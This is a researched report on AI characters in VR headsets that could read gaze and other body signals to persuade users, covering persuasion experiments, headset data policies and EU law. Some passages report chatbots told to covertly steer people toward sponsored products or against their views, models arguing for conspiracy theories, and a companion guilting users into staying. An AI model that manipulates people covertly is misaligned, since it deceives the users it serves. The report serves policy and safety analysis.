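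| How participants found a book | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

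The labels made no statistically significant difference. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice, and only 14.6% of people in the last group reported any bias. The chatbots needed no gaze data to do this. They could recommend one book over another, praise it and answer questions about it.

The stakes were low, however. Participants paid nothing for the book, and about two thirds gave it up for a dollar. Persuasion changed which book people picked but made no clear difference to how many kept it. For the virtual car showroom, this suggests that an AI character might be good at steering a visitor from one model to another. It is much weaker evidence about whether the character could sell a car to someone who came in to look around.

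### Does personalisation work?

Sceptics rely mainly on large experiments with text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some versions of the models received personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some cases their age, gender and politics. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, and no method increased it by more than one point.

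Other changes mattered more. A model told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, depending on the model. That supports Rosenberg's view that dialogue is more persuasive than a brochure. But a chatbot without personal data already adapts to each person, because it can read their replies. Body signals would have to add something useful that the person's own words did not.

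Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to software that learns from thousands of customers. They used 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This increased the change in opinion by 2.3 points for two openly available models but only about 0.6 points on average for commercial ones. The program learned only from text, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with gaze data.

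*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) is usually cited as evidence to the contrary. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with this information than without it.

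The study no longer supports that second claim. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports a calculation error and puts the advantage of personalised over ordinary GPT-4 at 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128% (*p* = 0.07). The corrected result is compatible with no benefit from personalisation and with a large one.

Personalisation may make more difference in written messages than in conversations, because a written message can't adapt once the reader has it and so depends more on what the writer knows beforehand. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 1,788 people and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones.

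All of these studies used facts about people that stay the same during a conversation, or opinions they had stated. A body signal reflects a person's reaction to the agent's last sentence, so it could be more useful than those facts and opinions, or it could be mostly noise. The text studies can't show which, but they do show that a plausible idea about personalisation can produce a very small effect when tested on tens of thousands of people.

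### What a signal is worth

A simple calculation helps to explain why the gains are small. Suppose a seller has two arguments for a car, one about running costs and one about safety. Half the customers care more about costs and half care more about safety. Each argument succeeds with 30% of the customers it suits and 20% of the others. If the seller picks the right argument for a share *a* of customers, the share who buy is

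*S*(*a*) = 0.30*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*) = 0.20 + 0.10*a*.

A seller who chooses between two arguments at random picks the right one half the time and persuades 25% of customers. Using a body signal to pick the right argument 60% of the time raises this to 26%. Knowing the right argument for every customer would raise it only to 30%.

Suppose the seller finds a third argument, such as a week's free trial, that persuades 28% of people. The signal would have to be more than 80% accurate for the first two arguments to be worth using instead. This is one reason personalisation adds so little to a strong generic argument.

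The result depends heavily on how differently people respond to the same argument. If each argument succeeded with 50% of the customers it suited and none of the others, choosing at random would persuade 25% of customers, a 60% accurate signal would raise that to 30%, and a perfect one would raise it to 50%. In general, the gain over choosing at random is (*a* − ½) × *d*, where *a* is the signal's accuracy and *d* is the difference between an argument's success rate with the people it suits and its success rate with everyone else. If *d* is small, even an accurate sensor is of little use to a persuader.

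Repeated readings could make the signal more accurate. With 25 independent readings, each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 85% of the time, and the seller would succeed with 28.5% of customers instead of 26%. But readings from one person are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

More time also helps a seller who has no sensors at all. If the first argument fails, the seller can try the second. Supposing that the first failure doesn't harden the customer's mind, the two together succeed with

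1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 44%

of customers. That is well above the 30% that perfect knowledge yields with one argument. Real customers do get tired and annoyed, so 44% is too optimistic, but a character that keeps people in conversation may gain more from the extra time than from reading their pupils.

An effect too small to matter to most customers can still matter to a large company. If the share of customers who buy rises from 25% to 26%, the outcome is the same for 99 customers in 100, but the company makes 10,000 extra sales for every million customers. A large company can also test hundreds of arguments and keep the ones that appeal strongly to particular groups, which would increase *d* as well as *a*. The text experiments compared only a handful of strategies, so they may understate how persuasive a company's arguments could become after years of testing.

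### Better than human experts

AI is very persuasive even without personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

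AI also did better when real money was involved. People who had talked to AI or to a professional fundraiser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These results are evidence against the view that conversation hardly ever changes minds, but they give little support to Rosenberg's explanation of how AI would change them. AI's advantage seems to have come from giving more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, persuasion closely tracked the number of factual claims, whether or not they were accurate.

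A character that talks would lose part of this advantage. A 294-word reply takes two minutes to say at about 150 words a minute. The unrestricted AI wrote around 1,900 words in a typical conversation, and the restricted one about 350. If a headset character spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation, it would say about 1,050 words, roughly midway between the two. It might recover some of the difference by showing charts and prices in the scene while it talked.

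A lifelike face could also make a character less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Geoff Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants argued with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. If a realistic character makes people respond as they would to a human salesman, they may argue back more. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive.

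### From experiments to everyday life

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for a single openly persuasive conversation.

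The comparison doesn't show that hiding an aim makes persuasion 20 times weaker, because the stealth chatbot waited for the topic to arise and many people may have heard very little of its case. The experiment also differs from that of Wei and colleagues, whose chatbot argued openly and hid only its use of body signals. Velez and colleagues do show that a persuader needs people's attention, and that a chatbot that waits for an opening won't get much of it. A showroom character can seek that attention by walking up to a visitor and starting to talk about cars, though the visitor can leave or easily take off the headset.

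The effects of a conversation fade as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it to visible effect, and he finds no evidence of this. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Tadepalli's argument has some force for text chatbots, which every campaign can use, but none for characters that read body signals, because hardly anyone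 could have deployed one. A one-point change in a close election would also be very hard to detect from outside.

Such a character could reach few people for now. There appears to be no public count of headsets with eye tracking in use, but Meta's main headset doesn't have it and its new glasses won't ship until 2027. In 2025, Meta said one free virtual reality game had more than a million monthly players. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so anyone who wants to influence a large population today would choose chatbots.

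### Harms in different settings

**Sales** is the most likely first use of the technology. Sellers have a motive, they can see immediately whether the persuasion worked, and its effect only has to last until the customer buys. Most of the losses would be small, such as a worse book or an unnecessary extra on a car. They would be serious for loans, insurance and other products that are expensive and hard to compare. A customer who can return the product a week later has some protection, because much of the persuasion may have worn off by then.

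**Political persuasion** must last until polling day to affect an election, and the other side can respond. Campaigns are nevertheless experimenting with AI conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that they use AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. If a headset character spoke to 2% of voters and changed one in 100 of their votes, it would change 200 votes per million, which could decide only an extremely close election.

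False claims are probably a greater danger in politics than pupil readings. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told language models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it. Instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. This suggests that the same instruction would also work in a headset, at least when the developer wants the character to tell the truth.

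**Fraud** is different because a criminal can profit even if nearly everyone refuses. The average effect of persuasion matters less than its effect on the few people who are confused, lonely or frightened. If the sensors picked up a victim's growing suspicion, the character could change the subject or offer reassurance. The losses can be ruinous, and the fraudster doesn't care about repeat business. But fraudsters already succeed by telephone, and a headset app would leave more traces than a call. AI helps fraudsters mainly by removing the need to hire people to talk to victims.

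The existing experiments are least informative about **companionship**. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaders who were strangers to the people they talked to, and note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A companion that talks to someone every evening would have hundreds of chances to bring up a subject. It would also learn the person's normal pupil size, voice and moods. It might do harm without changing any opinion, for example by making its user feel guilty about ending a conversation. Velez and colleagues' result is mildly reassuring here, but their chatbot was not a companion and pursued a single political topic.

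**Children** have less experience of sales tactics and are worse at recognising them, so a friendly character with something to sell could have a larger effect on them than on adults. The experiments described here offer almost no evidence on this because they recruited adults. Meta initially let only adults talk to the AI characters on Horizon, which would prevent much of the harm if the age checks worked. But many people who play social games in headsets are children, and some use an adult's account.

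### Where the two sides part

Rosenberg's argument requires people to differ greatly in which tactics work on them (a large *d* in the calculation above) and their bodies to reveal the difference (a large *a*). The text experiments suggest that *d* is small for political arguments, since the same facts tend to move most people. It could well be larger in a shop, where one customer wants a powerful engine and another wants a low monthly payment. But customers will often say which they want if the character asks, in which case sensors would add no useful information.

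They also expect different effects from repeated meetings. Experiments lasting 14 minutes greatly understate the danger if an agent gets better at persuading a person each time they meet, as Rosenberg's continuity asymmetry implies, but overstate it if people grow bored or wary and the effects fade between meetings. The longest test so far lasted eight weeks and used neither a headset nor an agent that adapted to body signals.

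Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. A one-point gain is a minor nuisance to a customer, a good return for a large company and possibly a reason for a regulator to act. People who regard secretly reading a customer's pupils as manipulation object to it whether or not it sells more cars. For them, the size of the effect matters mainly in deciding how much effort to put into preventing the practice.

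## What do headset makers let apps and AI characters read?

An AI character can adapt only to the body signals the headset's maker shares with apps. Meta, Google and Valve let apps receive continuous gaze data, while Apple withholds it from nearly all apps. None of the four appears to give apps pupil size or heart rate, which Wei and colleagues fed to their chatbot. The companies' rules mostly cover who may collect, store or sell the data, and barely address persuasion.

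| Headset | Continuous gaze data | Face, pupils and heart rate | Permission needed | What developers may do with eye data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest Pro | Yes | Facial expression | One for each app | Run and improve the app, but not sell the data or use it for marketing |
| Apple Vision Pro | No, except approximate data for approved streaming software | No pupil size or heart rate | One for each streaming session | Streaming only |
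| Samsung Galaxy XR | Yes, coarse or fine | Facial expression | Separate ones for coarse gaze, fine gaze and face | Google recommends specific consent before storing or sending it |
| Valve Steam Frame | Yes | None | None mentioned in Valve's developer guide | No rule in the guide |
| Magic Leap 2 (for businesses) | Yes | Pupil size | Separate ones for eye tracking and pupil size | Follow a transparency policy if the data leaves the headset |

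Meta's Quest 3 and, apparently, Xreal's Aura glasses don't track the eyes, so a character on those devices can read only the user's voice and movement. Sony's PlayStation VR2 does. In the horror game *Switchback VR*, some enemies move when the player blinks, so games on that headset clearly receive some eye data. The table does not cover Sony's terms for developers.

### Pupil size and heart rate

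The only eye data the Quest Pro gives apps is an estimate of where the user is looking. Google's *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025) describes an Android XR interface that returns each eye's position and direction and whether it is open or shut, but not the pupil's width. Google's *Understand permissions for XR* lists permissions for the eyes, face, hands and surroundings, but none for heart rate.

Valve's *Custom Engines* tells developers to read gaze on the Steam Frame through an extension to OpenXR, the standard that lets one app run on many makers' headsets. The extension doesn't provide pupil size or blinks, according to a technical guide, *OpenXR Eye Gaze Interaction (XR_EXT_eye_gaze_interaction)*. Developers who want more eye data need another extension from the headset's maker. The guide names HTC as one company that has one, so HTC is the most likely exception among makers of consumer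 headsets.

Specialised devices let apps read more data. Magic Leap, which makes augmented reality headsets for businesses, has separate permissions for eye tracking and pupil size, so a user can in principle allow eye tracking but refuse access to pupil size. According to Maynard and colleagues, the Varjo XR-4, a headset for research and industry, gives apps a raw stream of gaze data.

Wei and colleagues' prototype would lose both of its signals if a developer moved it from its specialised headset to a Quest Pro or a Galaxy XR. A smartwatch could supply heart rate instead, but the customer would have to own one and agree to connect it.

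The absence of some signals protects users less than one might expect. In the invented car showroom, the most useful readings were how long and how often the visitor looked at the price panel, which require only gaze data. The experiments that used gaze to time a question didn't need pupil or heart rate data either.

### Meta's eye-tracking notice

According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice*, which took effect on September 5, 2025, the Quest Pro deletes its images of the eyes after computing gaze data from them, and Meta does not collect or store the images on its servers.

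The gaze data has less protection. The headset constantly overwrites it, but Meta may process it on its own servers, for example to make a user's avatar look at the right person in a multiplayer app. If the headset crashes, the log it sends to Meta can include recent gaze data.

An app from Meta's store must ask the user's permission before it can use eye tracking. If the user agrees, the app receives gaze data in real time while the user is in the app. It never gets the pictures of the user's eyes or the calibration data, the corrections the headset stores for each eye. Meta lets outside developers use gaze data only for the purposes in its developer policy, but warns users that "we do not control" how a third-party app uses, stores or shares it. It advises users to give access only to apps they trust.

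Meta's firmest promise is to delete the pictures of users' eyes. This protects users, because a close-up of an eye shows the width of the pupil and the pattern of the iris, which can identify a person. But a sales character has little use for the pictures once it has the gaze data.

The permission also applies to the whole account. If a guest puts on a Quest Pro whose owner has turned on eye tracking, the headset may process the guest's eye data too, unless the guest turns the feature off. In its privacy policy for headsets and glasses, Meta (2026) tells parents that they cannot turn on eye tracking or facial expression tracking for a child's account, which is available from the age of ten. But a child who borrows an adult's headset doesn't get that protection.

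Some people worried from the start that Meta itself would use eye data to sell things. Android Authority's *Meta may use the Quest Pro's eye-tracking to serve ads* (2022) raised this concern about users who agree to share "additional data" with the company. Meta's current notice still has this option, which covers data about how people use the headset, "including eye tracking", and helps Meta to personalise their experiences. It isn't clear whether this means what users look at or only how often they use eye tracking. Meta lists avatars, image quality and interaction with virtual content as uses of gaze data, but does not list advertising.

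Both the notice and the 2026 privacy policy cover eye tracking only on the Quest Pro. Meta appears not to have published an eye-tracking notice yet for the Meta VR Glasses, which Heaney reports will run the same operating system as the Quest 3. It could still publish one before they ship.

### Would Meta allow the car showroom?

Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026), updated on July 2, sets out what other companies may do with the data. Its category for headset sensor data includes sound from the microphone, the headset's position, and computed data about the hands, body, face and gaze. Developers may use sensor data to run their app and improve the experience of the person it came from. They may also analyse it to improve the app, as long as the results don't identify anyone.

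Meta forbids developers to sell user data or, with a few stated exceptions, to use it for marketing or advertising. One exception lets a developer use account data, such as usernames, to tell customers about new features or its other apps, but expressly excludes sensor data. Meta also forbids developers to combine sensor data with the advertising ID, the code that lets advertisers recognise a device.

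Suppose the car dealer's character brings up monthly payments because the visitor keeps glancing at the price. Meta's policy seems to forbid this, because Meta considered when developers may use data to promote things and chose to exclude data from the sensors. The dealer could argue that the visitor came to a showroom to talk about cars, and that a character that notices her concerns gives her a better experience. That argument looks weak given the exclusion, but the policy doesn't define marketing, so its wording alone doesn't settle the question.

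Meta's policy is much clearer about sales than about other kinds of persuasion, so characters that aren't selling anything would find it easier to comply. A companion that detects when its user is about to leave, and says something touching to keep him there, isn't marketing anything at that moment. Its developer could describe longer conversations as a better experience. A campaign's character that tries to change someone's mind about immigration might count as advertising, but Meta doesn't mention political persuasion.

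The rule on profiling is narrower than the one on marketing. Developers may not use the data to profile people in a way that disadvantages them because of their race, religion, age, sex, disability, medical condition or another protected characteristic. Sorting customers by how often they look at prices would not in itself break this rule, but it might if the software learned to push expensive loans on older customers, even without data on their age.

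Meta also bans using the data to identify people, and gives gait recognition as an example. This should rule out a character that recognizes returning customers by their movements, even when the customers use a new name.

The policy is less clear about whether the showroom's software could learn from thousands of customers. Estimates of which tactic works best are averages that identify nobody, so they seem to fit the permission for analysis. But Meta separately forbids developers from combining sensor data with data they have collected themselves, unless the policy explicitly allows it. To learn which tactics work, the software would have to match each customer's glances to a record of whether she bought a car. If that record counts as the dealer's own data, the software couldn't make that match.

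A developer can send gaze data from the headset to a service provider, such as the company that runs the language model, under a written contract that limits the provider to working on the developer's behalf. The developer must also describe its use of the data in a privacy policy. A customer who read the car dealer's policy might therefore learn that the character uses her gaze, but few people read such policies.

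Enforcement is the weakest part. Meta reviews apps at least once a year and can remove those that break its rules. It may also audit developers' computers, but only for account data, which the policy treats as separate from sensor data. Someone testing the showroom for Meta would hear the character mention monthly payments but couldn't tell that four glances had prompted it. The evidence would be in the language model's prompt, on a server that Meta doesn't run.

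### Apple tells apps only what the user selected

Apple avoids most of these questions by not giving apps eye-tracking data. Tech Policy Press' *Where you look is personal* quotes Apple as saying that "only your final selections are transmitted". Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2024) adds that apps, websites and Apple itself don't receive eye input. Apps can, however, ask for permission to track users' hands.

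In a Vision Pro showroom, the character would learn that the visitor had selected the price panel, but not that she had glanced at it four times. The dealer could partly get around this by showing the price only when she selects the panel, so that every look at the price becomes a selection. The dealer could also put the car and the panel on opposite sides of the room, so that she has to turn her head to see the price. These methods are cruder than eye tracking, and the first would annoy some customers, but they might reveal much of what a salesperson wants to know.

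Apple has made one exception, for apps that stream virtual reality from another computer. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, WhisperTheWolf asked Apple to give these apps gaze data so that they could send sharp detail only where the wearer is looking. An Apple engineer replied that visionOS 27, the headset's operating system, now allows this for streaming software that Apple has reviewed. The data is only as precise as streaming requires, and the user has to agree at the start of every session.

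The streaming software also runs separately from the app that the user sees, so a dealer could stream a detailed showroom from a powerful computer without the showroom app receiving the eye data. Apple says it has added technical restrictions to keep the data inside the streaming software. Meta relies on developers to use the data only for permitted purposes, while Apple tries to make other uses technically difficult. Neither approach fully hides where a user looks, since Maynard and colleagues showed on other headsets that an app can estimate gaze from changes in rendering speed.

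### Coarse and fine gaze on Android XR

Google falls between Meta and Apple, offering apps gaze data at two levels of precision. Google intends the coarse level for avatars, whose eyes only have to point in roughly the right direction, and the fine level for selecting things by looking at them. Each level has its own permission, and Android classes both as "dangerous", which means an app has to request them while it is running. The user can therefore let an app animate an avatar's eyes without giving it precise gaze data.

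Coarse data could still be enough for a salesperson. Google gives no figure for its accuracy, but suppose that it is wrong by 5 degrees. At a distance of two metres, the error is

2 m × tan 5° ≈ 17 cm.

Coarse gaze data protects well against an app following what someone reads, but it does little to hide which object holds their attention. The character couldn't tell which line of the price panel the visitor was reading, but it could easily tell whether she was looking at the panel or at a car a metre away. The developer can also move objects further apart if the data is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

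Android's fine permission gives an app access to precise gaze data without limiting the app to one use of it. *Eye tracking and foveated rendering*, a developer guide for the Unity game engine, explains that an app needs this permission to draw the scene more sharply where the user is looking. A visitor might agree because she wants the car to look good, and the showroom could then also pass her gaze data to the sales character.

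Google calls eye-tracking data sensitive personal information and strongly recommends that apps get the user's active and specific consent before storing it or sending it anywhere. This applies to a character whose language model runs on a remote server, because the app has to send the server at least a summary of the data. Consent is only a recommendation in the technical documentation, but apps in Google's store must also follow Google Play's general rules on personal data.

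Apps need a separate permission to read facial expressions. They can also ask for video from the cameras that track the face, but Road to VR's *Google Confirms Android XR Allows Passthrough Camera Access* reports that they receive only video of an avatar. The avatar hides what the user looks like but presumably still shows a smile or a frown, since its purpose is to copy the user's expressions.

Apps can get head movement data more easily. Android XR has a permission for it, but Google exempts some fully immersive OpenXR apps, which need the head's direction to draw the scene. This makes head movement the hardest signal for platforms to withhold, and it is also the signal that has proved best at identifying people.

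### Voice

The microphone permission that lets a character hear a customer's words also gives the app her tone of voice. The app doesn't need separate permission to analyse her tone for signs of doubt.

Meta's developer policy counts sound from the microphone as sensor data, so the ban on marketing should apply to a customer's tone of voice as it does to her gaze. The policy is less clear about her words. It has a separate category for personal data that developers collect through their own apps, including what users enter through the headset, and its limits on use do not cover that category. A spoken remark that she can't afford more than $500 a month, which would help the dealer more than any measurement of her pupils, could fall into either category.

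### The platform's own characters

A headset maker's rules for developers don't apply to the headset maker itself. If Meta offered its own sales character, Meta's privacy policy and eye-tracking notice would apply instead. The notice allows Meta's apps to use gaze for interaction with virtual content, which could arguably include a conversation with an AI character. Apple's statement that it doesn't receive eye input is a stronger commitment, because it would also cover an assistant made by Apple.

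Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads to show them. UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December* reported that from December 16, 2025, these conversations, including voice conversations on Quest headsets, would influence the ads and posts people see on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers don't receive the conversations. In Meta's example, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Google was not using conversations with Gemini for targeted ads at the time, but had not ruled it out.

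Meta says it excludes conversations about religious and political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, but the list does not include money. A woman who asks the assistant whether she can afford a new car tells Meta about a worry that the showroom character had to guess from her eyes. Meta can then show her an ad on her phone days later.

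It is unclear whether the same applies to the AI characters in Horizon Worlds. Meta's 2026 privacy policy puts conversations with them in the same category as conversations with Meta AI. Meta keeps recordings and transcripts to provide the service and, depending on the user's settings, to improve its voice software, which can involve people listening to the recordings. It also uses people's activity in virtual reality to choose ads, but doesn't specify whether that includes what they say to a character. If another company supplies the character's voice service, that company's privacy policy applies instead.

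Users may not always realise that they are talking to one of these characters. Meta says in a help article that users can talk to AI characters "as you would any other player", and that the characters may look similar to others in Worlds but run on large language models. Anything a user says to a character by accident counts as part of the conversation, and so does background sound, which could include the voice of another person in the room.

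The article says that such characters exist, but it doesn't describe a label or any other sign that would help someone in a virtual crowd tell which figures are people. In the invented town meeting, where 20 of the 60 figures were AI characters, a visitor who had read the article would know only that some of the road's supporters might not be real people.

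## What does the law forbid or require?

No law in the European Union or the United States expressly forbids an AI character from choosing its arguments by tracking a customer's eyes. The EU bans AI manipulation that does significant harm and most emotion recognition at work and in education. Elsewhere, it requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition. In the United States, protection depends mainly on the state and the type of data collected. In both places, a character usually may not lie to a customer but may time a true statement for effect.

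### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must also show that the technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must have caused significant harm or been reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

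The European Commission explained how it interprets these terms in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

A subliminal technique uses sights or sounds too brief or faint for people to notice. A character that talks aloud about monthly payments isn't using one, even if the customer doesn't know why it chose the subject. The category of manipulative techniques fits better. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says the Commission includes in this category techniques that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. A customer's moment of doubt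 about the price could be such a situation.

A company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone. For example, software that learns from sales records could end up exploiting users' doubts without anyone designing it to. The company has a defence only if this effect was incidental and the company took appropriate precautions.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that a system may appeal to reason and emotions if it explains its objectives and how it works. A character that announced "I work for the dealer, and I can see what you look at" would therefore have a much better defence than one that didn't disclose this. But disclosure isn't always enough, since the ban also covers techniques that people can't resist even when they know about them.

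**Distortion.** Body signals might change only a small share of decisions, which makes it hard to prove that they changed any particular one. In the earlier invented example, 14% of visitors who kept glancing at the price ordered a car after hearing about monthly payments, compared with 9% after hearing about the warranty. If the talk of payments put nobody off, the share of its buyers who would not have bought after the other pitch is

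(14 − 9) / 14 ≈ 36%.

Any individual buyer would probably have bought the car anyway. A regulator could still use the figures for all visitors, because the ban also covers effects on groups. The best evidence would be the dealer's own sales log.

**Harm** is the hardest element to prove. The Commission counts financial, physical and psychological harm, and considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, as well as how vulnerable the people affected are. The showroom visitor would pay about $7,400 in interest at an ordinary rate, which is hardly significant harm if she can afford it. A loan she could not repay would be different. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the effect on each individual must be significant, so a company that takes a few dollars from each of a million people might escape the ban.

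The AI Act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory financial products. A sales character that learned to push expensive loans on customers who seemed short of money would be close to that example.

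### Emotion recognition

The AI Act also bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this to include recruitment and virtual workplaces. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. A car dealer therefore could not train its staff with a virtual customer that detected their nervousness. But the ban does not apply to a virtual salesman that infers a real customer's emotions.

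The law is less clear on whether an employer may infer intentions, such as a plan to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban mentions only emotions, while Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission thinks the ban covers intentions too. An employer that relied on the narrower reading would take a considerable risk, but would have a reasonable argument based on the text of the law.

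Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition, but since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required them to tell people about it. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a message shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The Act doesn't require the company to explain why it uses emotion recognition, although data protection law does.

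Such a notice could satisfy the AI Act but do little to protect a customer. In Wei and colleagues' small study, telling people about the sensing made no clear difference to how much their opinions changed.

The duty to inform people applies only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The AI Act's definition of biometric data seems to include gaze, pupil size and heart rate because, unlike the definition in EU data protection law, it does not require that the data can identify anyone. The Commission uses this broader definition, but according to an introductory passage in the AI Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the narrower one. If the courts chose the narrower definition, the rules would not cover many systems that read emotions from the body.

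These rules might not cover software trained on sales records under either definition, because it never infers that a customer is worried. A regulator could argue that predicting a purchase means inferring an intention, but the AI Act doesn't define intentions. Fewer legal duties might therefore apply to a system trained on sales records than to one that guesses how a customer feels.

The Commission regards all emotion recognition systems that the AI Act does not ban as "high-risk". Companies will have to document these systems, manage their risks, keep automatic logs and provide for human oversight. These duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until December 2, 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a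 reason to launch early. The Omnibus left the bans on manipulation and emotion recognition unchanged, and added two bans on AI-generated sexual material that took effect on December 2, 2026.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since August 2026, companies have also had to design AI characters so that people know they are talking to AI. The Commission's guidelines expressly include avatars in virtual reality. The rule has an exception for cases where it is obvious that a character is AI. The Commission applies this exception to characters in a single-player game if every user would recognise them as AI, but not to realistic, humanlike avatars in immersive environments.

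One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to disclose that a character is an AI, but a sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The Commission expects reminders in riskier cases, such as financial advice or long conversations in immersive settings with people who may be distressed. An AI agent that can negotiate or conclude contracts must also disclose whom it is acting for.

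Rosenberg's imaginary couple in a coffeehouse might avoid this duty, since they talk to each other and not to the man they are trying to influence. The Commission requires a genuine exchange, and it is doubtful whether a glance or a smile from the man would count as his part in one. But an older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, always forbids sellers from posing as consumers. A sponsor who invented two happy car owners would break that rule even if no one could prove harm.

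### European data protection and consumer law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes data about an identifiable person. It requires a legal basis, such as consent, and a clear statement of what the data is for. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. Gaze data that a character uses only to choose an argument would normally get only ordinary protection. Heart rate may count as health data, and the company would then probably need explicit consent. A separate EU privacy rule generally requires consent before an app takes data from a user's device, unless the data is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

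Customers can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. The showroom would need to let a visitor talk to the character with eye tracking turned off.

In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority used the GDPR to order Budapest Bank to stop using AI to detect emotions in customers' voices, and fined it 250 million forints. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and still found a breach. This precedent is probably a more immediate threat to a European showroom than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because the authority did not have to show that the bank had changed anyone's decision.

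A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but as of July it still had to pass through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. This ban could apply to a social platform that hosts the showroom, but not to a dealer's own app. It doesn't apply to conduct already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so it adds fairly little.

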